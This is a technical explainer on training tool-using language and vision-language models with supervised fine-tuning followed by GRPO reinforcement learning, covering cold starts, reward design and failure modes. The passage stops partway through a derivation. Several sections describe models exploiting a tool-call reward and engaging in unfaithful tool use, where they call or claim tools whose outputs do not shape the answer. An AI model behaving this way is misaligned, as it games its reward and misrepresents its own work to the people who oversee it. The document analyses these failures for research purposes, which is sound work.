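# Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in tool-using models, and how the second stage can end in unfaithful tool use

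## How a tool-using model is trained in two stages

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A vision-language model works the same way but also takes images as input. Neither can search the web, run a program or enlarge part of a photograph on its own. Developers add these abilities by attaching a program that scans the model's text for commands in an agreed format, executes them and inserts the results into the text, which the model then continues. Each command is called a tool call, and its result is called the tool output.

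Most open recipes teach tool use in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates recorded examples. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model in *CodeV* to answer questions about images by writing Python code, say that most recent work on visual agents follows this order. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) still uses it, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, on 6,960 filtered recordings and then applying RL on 16,000 questions.

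### One attempt, from question to answer

Suppose someone gives such a model a large photograph of a crowded square and asks what colour the dog's collar is. The dog takes up so little of the picture that the collar is blurry. The model writes a line of reasoning (there is a dog near the fountain, at the lower left) and then a tool call with the coordinates of a rectangle. The program crops the photograph to that rectangle, enlarges it and returns it as a new image. The collar is now clear, and the model writes that it is red and stops.

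That whole record, from the question to the final answer, is a trajectory, or rollout. Hou and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T), \qquad x = (V, Q),$$

where $V$ is the image and $Q$ the question. Each action $a_t$ is a thought, a tool call or the final answer. The observation $o_t$ is the tool output, and it is empty unless $a_t$ was a tool call. The model draws each action from $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_{t-1})$, where $h_{t-1}$ is everything that has happened so far and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The RL literature calls $\pi_\theta$ the policy.

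The same scheme covers text tools. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics system, generation pauses when the model closes a block of code. A sandbox runs the code, and the output goes back into the text between two tags. Error messages go back too, so a trajectory can contain a failed call, a repair and a second try.

This notation doesn't require the answer to depend on the tool output. The model could crop a patch of empty pavement and still answer "red", because the coarse view was enough or because it guessed. Hou and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the model crops the wrong region and analyzes it incorrectly, but still gives the correct final answer.

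### Stage one: imitating recordings

Today the recordings come mostly from stronger models. The usual filter is rejection sampling, which means collecting many attempts and keeping those that pass a test, nearly always whether the final answer is right. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, built a web-search agent this way. They had large open reasoning models solve difficult search questions and kept only trajectories that ended in a correct answer, had at most 32,000 tokens and contained more than five tool calls. Just over 2,000 examples were enough for their first stage.

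They also discarded the strong models' long-winded thoughts, kept the sequence of actions and observations, and had another model write a short justification for each step. That model was given both the action and the observation that followed, so the reasoning in these demonstrations is a reconstruction, even though each thought is supposed to come before the action.

Other teams start from material that contained no tool use. Feng and colleagues took written solutions to mathematics problems and used a prompt to replace the hand calculations with code and its output, then dropped any sample with broken formatting or a wrong final answer. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think*, wanted a model that finds accidents and crimes in long videos by extracting suspicious segments. Human annotators had already marked when each event began and ended. The team used Gemini-2.5-Pro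 and GPT-4o to write traces that arrive at those marks, then filtered the results. A filter that checks only the final answer will keep a trace with a useless crop if the answer happens to be right.

Training on the recordings uses the ordinary next-token loss with one change. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, Gao and colleagues minimise

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} m_t \,\log\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

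Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded token $x_t$, given everything before it. The loss at that position is about 0.11 when $p_t$ is 0.9 and about 0.69 when $p_t$ is 0.5. Lowering the sum of these losses makes the recording more probable.

The change is the mask $m_t$, which equals 1 for tokens the model should write and 0 for the rest. In the collar example, the reasoning, the coordinates and the answer count towards the loss, while the question and the returned crop do not. Li and colleagues explain in *WebSailor* that they want to train the agent's decisions, meaning its thoughts and actions. Without the mask, the loss would also train the model to predict search results and interpreter output, and so to invent text that only the environment should supply. Masked tokens stay in the context, so the answer can still depend on the crop.

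However, if the full view and the wording of the question already make "red" the likely answer, the model can reach a low loss on that token while making little use of the crop. The loss measures how closely the model's output matches the recording, with no separate term for whether the tool output influenced the answer.

Imitation has a second limit, which researchers call exposure bias. During SFT the model always continues from the recorded text, never from its own mistakes, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad search or a crop that missed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of agents that investigate questions on the web, that SFT makes no direct use of feedback from the environment, such as a tool that fails. Both are reasons for a second stage. The first stage produces a model called the cold-start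 checkpoint.

### Stage two: reinforcing the model's own attempts

RL needs questions, a way to run the tools and a rule for scoring attempts, but no recordings. For each question, the current model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. Hou and colleagues use eight rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which popularized this style of training for reasoning models, uses sixteen.

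The simplest scoring rule is the outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Feng and colleagues give +1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise, and deliberately leave out any reward for code that runs. Many other recipes supplement this reward. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a format reward for placing the reasoning between the required tags, and several visual agents add an invocation bonus, which rewards calling a tool regardless of what the call achieves.

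The algorithm that turns scores into weight changes is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO has no critic. It uses the average score of the group as its estimate, which, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, makes training much cheaper. Each rollout gets an advantage:

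$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above the average for its group, which is the set of rollouts on the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gao and colleagues omit this step because they found training on long tool-using trajectories more stable without it.

Training then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, here in the token-by-token form:

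$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big)\right]$$

The length $|\tau_i|$ counts the tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$. This sum excludes tool outputs for the same reason as in stage one. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the rollout. At the first step every ratio is 1. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the ratio, so the update makes those tokens more probable. A negative advantage makes them less probable.

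Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective for a rollout with a positive advantage stops rising once a token is 1.2 times as probable as before. For a rollout with a negative advantage, it stops rising once the token's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value.

The last term, the KL penalty, limits how far the model can move from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the whole of training. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually the cold-start checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates it as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference policy's probability for the sampled text divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient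 $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

RL starts from the weights of the SFT checkpoint, so the first rollouts use tools as the demonstrations did. The checkpoint is also the reference policy, and a KL term penalises the model for moving away from it during training. Hou and colleagues use their SFT model for both purposes and credit the KL term with preserving sensible patterns of tool use.

In practice, the fine-tuned model often doesn't serve as a fixed reference during reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), both on tool use in mathematics, omit the KL term, the former to encourage exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* keeps the term with a small coefficient of 0.001 but replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. In recipes like these, the demonstrations shape the second stage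 mainly through the starting weights, and no term in the objective penalizes the model if its tool habits fade.

### Four attempts at the collar question

A small group of attempts shows what an outcome-only reward can and cannot distinguish. Suppose the model attempts the question about the dog's collar four times and receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
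|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crop shows the collar, answer right | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B | Crop shows empty pavement, answer right | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| C | No tool call, answer right | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| D | Crop shows the collar, answer wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75, which gives the advantages in the fourth column. Rollouts A, B and C have the same advantage, so looking in the right place, looking in the wrong place and not looking at all receive equal credit. No rescaling separates them. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all four advantages by the same factor, and scoring wrong answers −1, as *ReTool* does, doubles them.

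GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In B, the update makes the useless coordinates more probable along with the correct answer. In D, the model cropped the right region but misread it, so the update makes the good coordinates less probable. This decrease is weighted three times as heavily as the increase for A's good coordinates, so this group, taken alone, discourages the model from cropping well.

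The formula also has a smaller effect. It divides each rollout's sum by its length, so the three correct rollouts carry equal total weight. C has no tool call, so its weight is spread over fewer tokens, and each one is reinforced somewhat more strongly.

Hou and colleagues describe why outcome rewards can still teach tool use over many groups of rollouts. Rollouts of the same question differ at particular steps, and if the better ones tend to share a decisive tool call, their higher advantages will make that call more probable. But this works only to the extent that the tool call affects whether the answer is correct. Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time after good crops and 60% after bad ones. Good crops then earn more reward on average, so training favours them. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time whichever region it crops, an outcome-only reward doesn't favour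 good crops.

The choice of questions also matters, because when the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Gao and colleagues discard such questions. Hou and colleagues ran the untrained model eight times on each question and removed those it got right all eight times (the cutoff was more than 90%). These filters keep questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, but they do not check whether the tool makes the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

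### Where the recipe came from

The two-stage order predates current reasoning models. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and asked it to answer long-form questions and cite references. They reasoned that a model trained only on ordinary text could not operate the browser because it did not know the format of valid commands. So they recorded about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained the model to imitate them.

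For the second stage, the team had no reference answers to score against. They collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. They then ran PPO, with the reward model's score given at the end of each episode and a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the imitation model. This process had all the parts of today's pipeline, but RL did not give the best results. Judges preferred the largest RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. That figure rose to 68% when the team instead drew 64 answers from the imitation model and kept the one the reward model ranked highest, and their best system used this method in place of RL.

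In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* moved the emphasis to RL with answers that a program can check. It describes two models, neither of which used tools. The DeepSeek team trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team trained the second model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which they called cold-start data, before applying RL. Further rounds of both kinds of training followed.

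*ReTool* extended this pattern to tool use in April 2025, using a Python interpreter as the tool. It trained with PPO, while later recipes mostly use GRPO. On the same competition, the model scored 26.7% before this training, 40.9% after the cold start and 67.0% after 400 steps of RL.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, *ReTool* and *WebSailor*, "cold start" refers to supervised training before RL. In *ToolRL*, however, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) use "GRPO Cold Start" for RL applied to an instruction-tuned model with no supervised stage on tool use, and they contrast it with GRPO on a model that has had one. A reader who assumes the usual meaning will reverse the comparison in their tables. It is safer to keep "cold start" for the supervised stage and to call the alternative RL without a cold start, or zero-RL. About half of the web-research agents that Li and colleagues tabulate in their survey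 skip the supervised stage.

"Curriculum" usually means arranging training material by difficulty or purpose. The survey uses it that way, for instance to describe a system that first practises broad searching and then concise, targeted queries. Hou and colleagues use "two-stage curriculum" to mean only that SFT comes first and RL second.

### Three ways the second stage can go wrong

*Format collapse* happens when the model stops producing well-formed tool calls during RL. The program that runs the tools must parse a call before executing it, so a call with a missing bracket or tag does nothing. In WebGPT's browser, an invalid command used up one of the allowed actions and had no other effect.

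*Tool abandonment* happens when the model stops calling tools and answers from text reasoning alone. It shows up as a fall in the tool initiation rate, the share of rollouts that contain at least one tool call. *PRIOR* (2026) reports one run in which this rate fell from 59.80% to 0.12% over 64 GRPO updates. This is a problem when the model skips tools even where they would help. A single answer without a tool call, like rollout C, is not a failure and may simply be efficient.

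*Unfaithful tool use* means the model calls tools, or claims to have called them, but their outputs do not contain the needed evidence or do not influence what follows. Rollout B is an example. It is the hardest of the three to notice, because the calls parse, the initiation rate stays high and the answers can be right. A person, or a second model acting as judge, has to open the crop and check its contents.

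Hou and colleagues link this last failure to the second stage. They accept that the cold start is important but warn that without proper handling during RL it "can easily diverge and result in unfaithful trajectories". "Diverge" here more plausibly means that the model drifts away from the tool use it was taught, rather than that training becomes numerically unstable, a common meaning in optimisation. On that reading, the warning implies that the demonstrations taught faithful tool use and RL then weakened it. Inspecting only the finished model cannot show whether this happened, because a model that crops the wrong region after RL may have done so before RL too, and may have learned it from its demonstrations.

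## Whether the cold start is necessary

Hou and colleagues call the cold start important, yet about half of the web-research agents in Li and colleagues' survey go without one. The case for it is an argument about what RL has to work with:

1. RL can reinforce only what the model already does in some of its rollouts.
2. A model with no training on a tool seldom calls it usefully, and may answer less accurately with the tool than without it.
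3. So RL alone teaches the model to leave the tool out.

A small calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose the model calls a tool with probability $p$ and otherwise answers from text. It is right with probability $q_{\text{tool}}$ after a call and $q_{\text{text}}$ without one. Under an outcome-only reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is $J = p\,q_{\text{tool}} + (1-p)\,q_{\text{text}}$. If training adjusts $p$ through a score $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then

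$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p\,(1-p)\,(q_{\text{tool}} - q_{\text{text}}).$$

The last factor determines whether tool use rises or falls. A model that is right 50% of the time with the tool and 70% without it will learn to call the tool less, even if a more skilled model would benefit from it. The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how fast tool use changes. It is 0.25 when the model calls the tool half the time and about 0.01 when it calls the tool once in a hundred attempts, so the use of a helpful but rarely tried tool grows about 25 times more slowly.

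The calculation holds both accuracies fixed, but they change in real training. RL also favours good tool calls over bad ones, which raises $q_{\text{tool}}$, so a model without a cold start has to become good at using the tool before it stops calling it. A cold start raises $p$ before RL begins and, if the demonstrations are good, raises $q_{\text{tool}}$ too. A model can also learn to keep using the tool without a cold start if it is already competent with the tool, if the questions are impossible without it, or if the reward credits the call itself.

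### An image agent that dropped its tool

Hou and colleagues report what the argument predicts. When they applied RL directly to instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5-VL, rollouts that used code were right less often on average than direct answers. The models could write Python but couldn't use it to answer questions about images, and they soon reasoned only in text. The paper doesn't give the two accuracies. The comparison is also loose, because it averages over different questions and a model may write code mostly on the harder ones, while GRPO compares rollouts of the same question.

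The team's benchmark scores support the cold start less than this account suggests. In the table below, the tool-step reward in the last row is a judge model's score for each crop. The perception average covers V\*, HRBench-4K and HRBench-8K, which contain questions about details in large images, and VLMBlind, which tests simple visual perception. The "large images" column averages only the first three.

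| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reasoning | Perception | Large images | VLMBlind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 62.8 | 69.1 | 43.9 |
| RL without a cold start | 52.9 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 46.6 |
| Cold start only | 47.7 | 61.7 | 70.8 | 34.4 |
| Cold start, then RL on accuracy only | 51.2 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 43.8 |
| Cold start, then RL with tool-step reward | 54.2 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 46.7 |

After the cold start alone, the model scores below the untrained one on both the perception and reasoning averages. With RL alone, it scores about five points higher on each, even though it hardly uses tools by the end of training. The
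 perception drop comes entirely from VLMBlind, where the score fell by 9.5 points, while all three large-image scores rose slightly. The largest reasoning drop was on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, from 55.2 to 48.4. The 333,000 demonstrations, mostly about manipulating images with code, taught a habit that helped a little where cropping is useful and lowered accuracy elsewhere.

The full pipeline beats RL without a cold start by 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.7 on perception, but it also includes the tool-step reward, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the cold start. The fourth row, which uses an accuracy-only reward after the cold start, is a closer comparison. That model scores 1.7 points lower on reasoning than RL without a cold start and 0.5 higher on perception, which is close to a draw. Its clearest advantage is on V\*, at 82.7 against 78.5, or about eight of that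 benchmark's 191 questions. On HRBench-8K it is about a point behind.

Even this comparison may not isolate the cold start, because the paper doesn't state which reward was used for the run in the second row. An appendix describes direct RL runs in which the model exploited the tool reward when it was easy to earn and avoided code entirely once the team added penalties. So at least some of those runs used more than an accuracy reward.

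The accuracy-only run after the cold start also eventually drifted towards text-only reasoning, so the demonstrations got the model to use tools but did not keep it using them. For this model and this tool, there is fairly good evidence that a cold start is needed for tool use, but only weak evidence that it is needed for accuracy.

Direct RL also collapsed for Gao and colleagues' video-anomaly agent. The ImagineAgent and VepAgent papers both report falling tool use under direct RL, but their wording is so similar that the two reports are best counted as one observation.

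### Search questions that text alone cannot answer

*WebSailor* (Li et al.) reports a different result for web search. It trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with RL directly and, separately, with RL after fine-tuning on the paper's filtered trajectories. The directly trained model made steadily more tool calls throughout training instead of abandoning its tools.

The difference probably depends on how well the model does without the tool. On V\*, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B already scores 75.0, so an image agent loses little by not cropping. On BrowseComp-en, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts, Qwen-2.5-32B scores 0.6 without tools. When $q_{\text{text}}$ is close to zero, answering from text gets almost no reward, so RL should not favour it.

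Direct RL still ended with much lower accuracy than RL after a cold start. Its accuracy rose by more during training, but from a lower start. The gap at the end of training was widest on BrowseComp-en, the hardest test. The model with the cold start made many tool calls from the beginning and kept making them, while the directly trained one never caught up.

Li and colleagues blame sparse reward. Even DeepSeek-R1, given browsing tools, solved only 38.9% of their training questions before filtering. If a weaker model solved one in a hundred, a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one success with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every answer would be wrong and the answer reward would provide no learning signal. If demonstrations raised the success rate to 10%, the probability would rise to $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%, giving roughly seven times as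 many groups with a useful signal. The WebSailor reward also gives a tenth of its weight to correct format, which can separate rollouts when all the answers are wrong, but this trains the model to place its tags properly rather than to search well.

Li and colleagues conclude that the cold start is indispensable for tasks like these, but their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. They ran RL for only 50 steps, because long rollouts made training slow, whereas *ReTool* used 400 and *CodeV* 200. They describe the final performance as converged, but a model whose tool use is still rising after 50 steps might have improved with more. The cold-start trajectories also came from stronger reasoning models, so some of the benefit may come from copying search strategies that a 32B model would be very unlikely to find by itself. That would still be a good reason to use demonstrations, and it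 is the one Li and colleagues emphasise.

An unfamiliar output language creates a similar difficulty on much shorter tasks. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to translate engineering requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how quantities such as altitude must behave over time. The model can call tools that convert units and durations, and it must write its answer as a tree in JSON, a standard data format. An answer that doesn't parse gets no outcome reward. Before training, the model produced a fully correct formula for 7% of the English requirements and 9% of the Chinese ones.

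Ye and colleagues use a short cold start to teach the JSON structure, then apply RL. Their reward is less strict than WebSailor's because it gives partial credit for partly correct trees and for valid tool steps. The demonstrations therefore mainly have to teach the model to write a tree that parses, after which it can learn from attempts that are still wrong.

### When skipping the demonstrations worked better

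The strongest evidence against a cold start comes from *ToolRL*. Qian and colleagues trained four small instruction-tuned models on 4,000 examples of tool calling. They trained one version of each model with GRPO alone and another with supervised fine-tuning on 400 selected examples followed by the same GRPO. The scores below are overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model chooses the right function, fills in its arguments correctly and declines functions that don't fit the request.

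| Model | Untrained | 400 demonstrations, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41 | 40.93 | 46.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04 | 46.42 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 39.25 | 58.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09 | 42.54 | 44.10 |

GRPO alone was also ahead for all four models on the other two benchmarks, API-Bank and Bamboogle, so it led in all twelve comparisons. The problem with the demonstrations is clearest in the 7B model. Before training, it correctly declined irrelevant tools 62.66% of the time. After fine-tuning and GRPO, the figure was 14.19%, against 76.68% for GRPO alone. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step factual questions, the fine-tuned version made 3.70 searches per question and got 29.6% right, while the version trained by GRPO alone made 1.63 searches and got 72.0% right. The demonstrations seem to have taught this model to call tools whether or not it needed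 them, the reverse of tool abandonment, and RL barely corrected the habit.

Qian and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning led the models to memorise and overfit. The fine-tuned models earned higher rewards than the others during RL, because the demonstrations resembled the RL data, but they did worse on the benchmarks. Choosing a model by its RL reward alone would therefore have favoured the ones that did worse on the benchmarks.

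However, *ToolRL* avoids most of the conditions that make a cold start attractive. The untrained 7B model already got 66% of one of BFCL's categories of function calls right. The prompt lists the available tools and spells out the format. The training data also splits long interactions into single steps and supplies the correct call for each step, so the reward can grade the call itself:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3.$$

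$R_{\max}$ counts the points for matching tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and $S_{\max}$ is the maximum possible for the step. A correct call that uses one tool with two parameters is worth four points: one for the tool's name, one for the set of parameter names and one for each value. A model that gets one value wrong earns three of the four and scores 1.5, on a scale from −3 to 3. The model can learn from nearly every attempt, and leaving out a required call lowers its reward.

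Qian and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing version of this reward, in which the same near miss scores −3. With this version and no demonstrations, the 1.5B model scored 36.72 on BFCL instead of 46.20, and the Llama model scored 35.95 instead of 44.10. Both scores are lower than the same models reached with the 400 demonstrations and no RL (40.21 and 41.22). The Qwen 3B model hardly changed, at 51.40. So for two of the three models in this test, going straight to RL beat training on the 400 demonstrations only because the reward gave partial credit.

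The RL algorithm also matters. With PPO instead of GRPO, the version with prior fine-tuning did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. *ToolRL* shows that a cold start can do harm, but not that it is unnecessary for long tasks with a single reward at the end.

### Agents trained by RL from the start

Search-R1, a question-answering agent that Jin, Zeng and colleagues released in 2025, is a better test of outcome-only training. According to Li and colleagues' survey, it had no cold start and its reward checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. The prompt specifies which two tags go around a search query and where the results will appear. That was enough for the model to learn to search and reason in a loop.

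Two features of the task help. A search query is ordinary text, so the model has almost no new language to learn. The training questions are also far easier than BrowseComp's. They come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which are collections of factual questions, and WebSailor reports that questions like HotpotQA's typically take one or two rounds of tool use. An untrained model will get some of them right by searching, and RL can build on those successes.

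Seven of the fifteen agents in the survey's table of training regimes, including Search-R1, skip the cold start. According to the survey, teams skip it for simplicity, so the count shows that direct RL is workable in this field but doesn't rule out drawbacks. Teams that use a cold start report steadier early training and faster convergence, though the survey doesn't settle how long the supervised stage should last.

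Comparing scores from different agents can't show whether the cold start is necessary. R1-Searcher-7B, which had no cold start, scores 0.4 on BrowseComp-en, while WebSailor-7B, which had one, scores 6.7. But R1-Searcher also trained on easier questions, which alone might explain the gap.

DeepEyes (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an image agent can also learn tool use, in this case cropping, through RL with no supervised stage. In Hou and colleagues' evaluation it scores 84.8 on V\*, the same as their full pipeline, and it keeps cropping. Its training differs in at least two ways from the direct runs that failed for Hou and colleagues. DeepEyes only has to specify a region to crop, whereas their model had to write a Python program. Its reward also includes an invocation bonus. If every rollout with a tool call earns an extra $b$, the last factor in the earlier formula becomes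 $q_{\text{tool}} + b - q_{\text{text}}$. A model that is 20 points less accurate with the tool will then learn to call it more often whenever $b$ is above 0.2. The bonus gives the model time to improve, but it rewards a useless crop as much as a good one. Only 57% of the agent's correct answers on V\* came with a crop that showed the object the question was about.

Demonstrations can also help without a supervised stage. *ICRL* (2026) puts worked examples of tool use in the prompts during RL and later removes them. The examples lead the model to try the tool from the first rollouts, and RL can then reinforce the attempts that succeed. Fine-tuning is therefore only one way to supply the successful tool use that RL needs to start from.

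### Why training does not stop after imitation

*ToolRL* tested whether more demonstrations could replace RL by fine-tuning on all 4,000 examples. On API-Bank, all four models did worse with 4,000 demonstrations than with 400. On BFCL, fine-tuning on all 4,000 lowered the 7B model's score from 41.97 to 36.53, while GRPO on the same data raised it to 58.38. (The 7B model's BFCL result after 400 demonstrations is best ignored, because it matches the 3B model's in six columns out of seven, which looks like a copying error.) The Llama model was an exception, scoring 44.16 on BFCL after all 4,000 demonstrations and 44.10 after GRPO.

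The quality of these demonstrations may explain part of the failure. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on long reasoning traces from a stronger model. They show a fine-tuned model copying phrases such as "but wait" without identifying the available tool as unsuitable. Shorter or better chosen traces might have done less damage.

In *CodeV*, RL with the tool-step reward added 6.5 points on reasoning and 8.0 on perception to the cold-start checkpoint, more than recovering the points lost in training on demonstrations. In *WebSailor*, Li and colleagues measured how often their models answered correctly in one attempt and how often they succeeded at least once in three. RL raised the first figure proportionally much more than the second. This suggests that much of the gain came from making the model do reliably what it could already do some of the time, as one would expect if RL can only reinforce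 behaviour that the model already samples.

Papers on tool use often cite a more general reason for adding RL. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks that included a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. When they changed the values of the face cards, models trained by RL adapted much better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) returned to the card game and traced much of the failure to training on a single fixed prompt, rather than to fine-tuning itself. With more varied prompts, fine-tuned models coped well with new instructions. Chu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning before RL helped by stabilising the format of the model's output, so their paper supports the two-stage order more than its title suggests.

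### What decides the matter

Differences in what the untrained models could already do explain part of the disagreement between these studies. In *ToolRL*, the 7B model had the highest untrained score on BFCL, and starting from demonstrations left it 19 points below GRPO alone. The other three models ended about two to seven points below. Hou and colleagues started with a model that could write code but did worse when it used code on images, and direct RL made it stop using the tool. Before training, a team can check whether the tool already helps by running the untrained model several times on each question, with and without the tool, and comparing the results for each question. If the tool does help, the case for a cold start is weak.

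Familiarity with the tool matters because it sets that starting level. A search query is close to ordinary writing, and a crop only requires specifying a region of the image. Writing a formula in temporal logic or a program that manipulates an image is harder, and a model that understands the question can still fail at it.

The need for a cold start also depends on how often a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. When every rollout fails in nearly all groups, as on WebSailor's questions, RL has little to learn from, and training needs either demonstrations or partial credit. Partial credit requires knowing what a good intermediate step looks like. *ToolRL* had a correct call for every step, but no such list of calls exists for an agent looking for an obscure fact on the open web, so a cold start is hardest to replace in long searches.

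No study here varies these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. There is also no agreed amount of supervised data. The supervised stages that helped ranged from about 2,000 trajectories in *WebSailor* to 333,000 samples in *CodeV*, but in *ToolRL*, a 7B model did worse when RL followed supervised training on 400 examples than with RL alone.

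## Why reinforcement learning keeps or drops the tool use it was taught

A model can lose the tool use that a cold start taught it, as happened in the accuracy-only run in *CodeV*. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues asked whether the demonstrations affect how much tool use remains after RL. They varied the number of tool calls per demonstration, kept the RL stage identical and measured how often each model still used its tools afterwards.

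### One RL recipe, three sets of demonstrations

The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and gave it two tools: an image zoom and a Python interpreter, which can calculate but has no access to the image. They built three sets of 2,000 trajectories each from the published recordings of five earlier projects. The tool-using trajectories contain one call in the Low set, two or three in Medium, and at least four in High. Each set has 750 zoom trajectories, 750 code trajectories and the same 500 direct answers, and the three sets have roughly equal numbers of tokens.

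After one pass of supervised fine-tuning, each model went through 32 GRPO updates on the same questions in the same order. Each update used 512 questions, five rollouts per question and an outcome-only reward. Hu and colleagues then tested the models on 6,431 questions about photographs, charts and mathematics, once with the tools available (tool-on) and once without (tool-off).

| Model | Tool-on accuracy | Tool-off accuracy | Tool initiation rate | Calls per tool-using rollout |
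|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, after SFT | 59.34 | 59.65 | 67.72 | 1.21 |
| Low, after RL | 67.67 | 67.66 | 75.04 | 1.32 |
| Medium, after SFT | 47.43 | 62.14 | 58.50 | 3.98 |
| Medium, after RL | 67.66 | 70.56 | 20.82 | 3.03 |
| High, after SFT | 43.45 | 63.52 | 50.60 | 5.59 |
| High, after RL | 66.24 | 68.90 | 5.38 | 6.32 |

The three models finished within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy with tools available, but Low used a tool on three in four questions and High on about one in nineteen. The accuracies alone don't show that two of the models had largely stopped using their tools. When High did use a tool, it still made about six calls, so RL reduced how often the model started using tools but not how many calls it made once it started.

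The tool-off column helps explain how High caught up. After fine-tuning, High was 20 points less accurate with its tools than without them. If it had simply stopped calling them and learned nothing else, its tool-on accuracy would have risen from 43.45 to roughly 63.5, most of the way to its final score. The same change would have accounted for about 15 of the 20 points Medium gained. Dropping the tool would have barely changed Low's accuracy, which was almost the same with or without it.

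Other models show a similar pattern. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two vision-language models with and without a zoom tool throughout RL. They counted the questions the model failed without the tool but got right with it available (gains), and those it got right without the tool but failed with it available (harms). Most of the improvement during training also appeared with the tool removed. RL changed the tool's effect mainly by reducing harms, and the models made little progress in using the tool on questions they could not answer unaided. Ma and colleagues also point out that as a model's unaided accuracy rises, fewer failures remain for the tool to fix. The tool therefore contributes less late in training, even if the model uses it just as well.

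### Which trajectories gain probability

Hu and colleagues explain the different outcomes with a simplified model of RL. Fix one question and list every trajectory the model might produce for it. Let $p(\tau,t)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ after training for time $t$, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. In each short step of length $h$, training chooses a new distribution $q$ that maximises

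$$\sum_\tau q(\tau)R(\tau) - \frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p(\cdot,t)\big].$$

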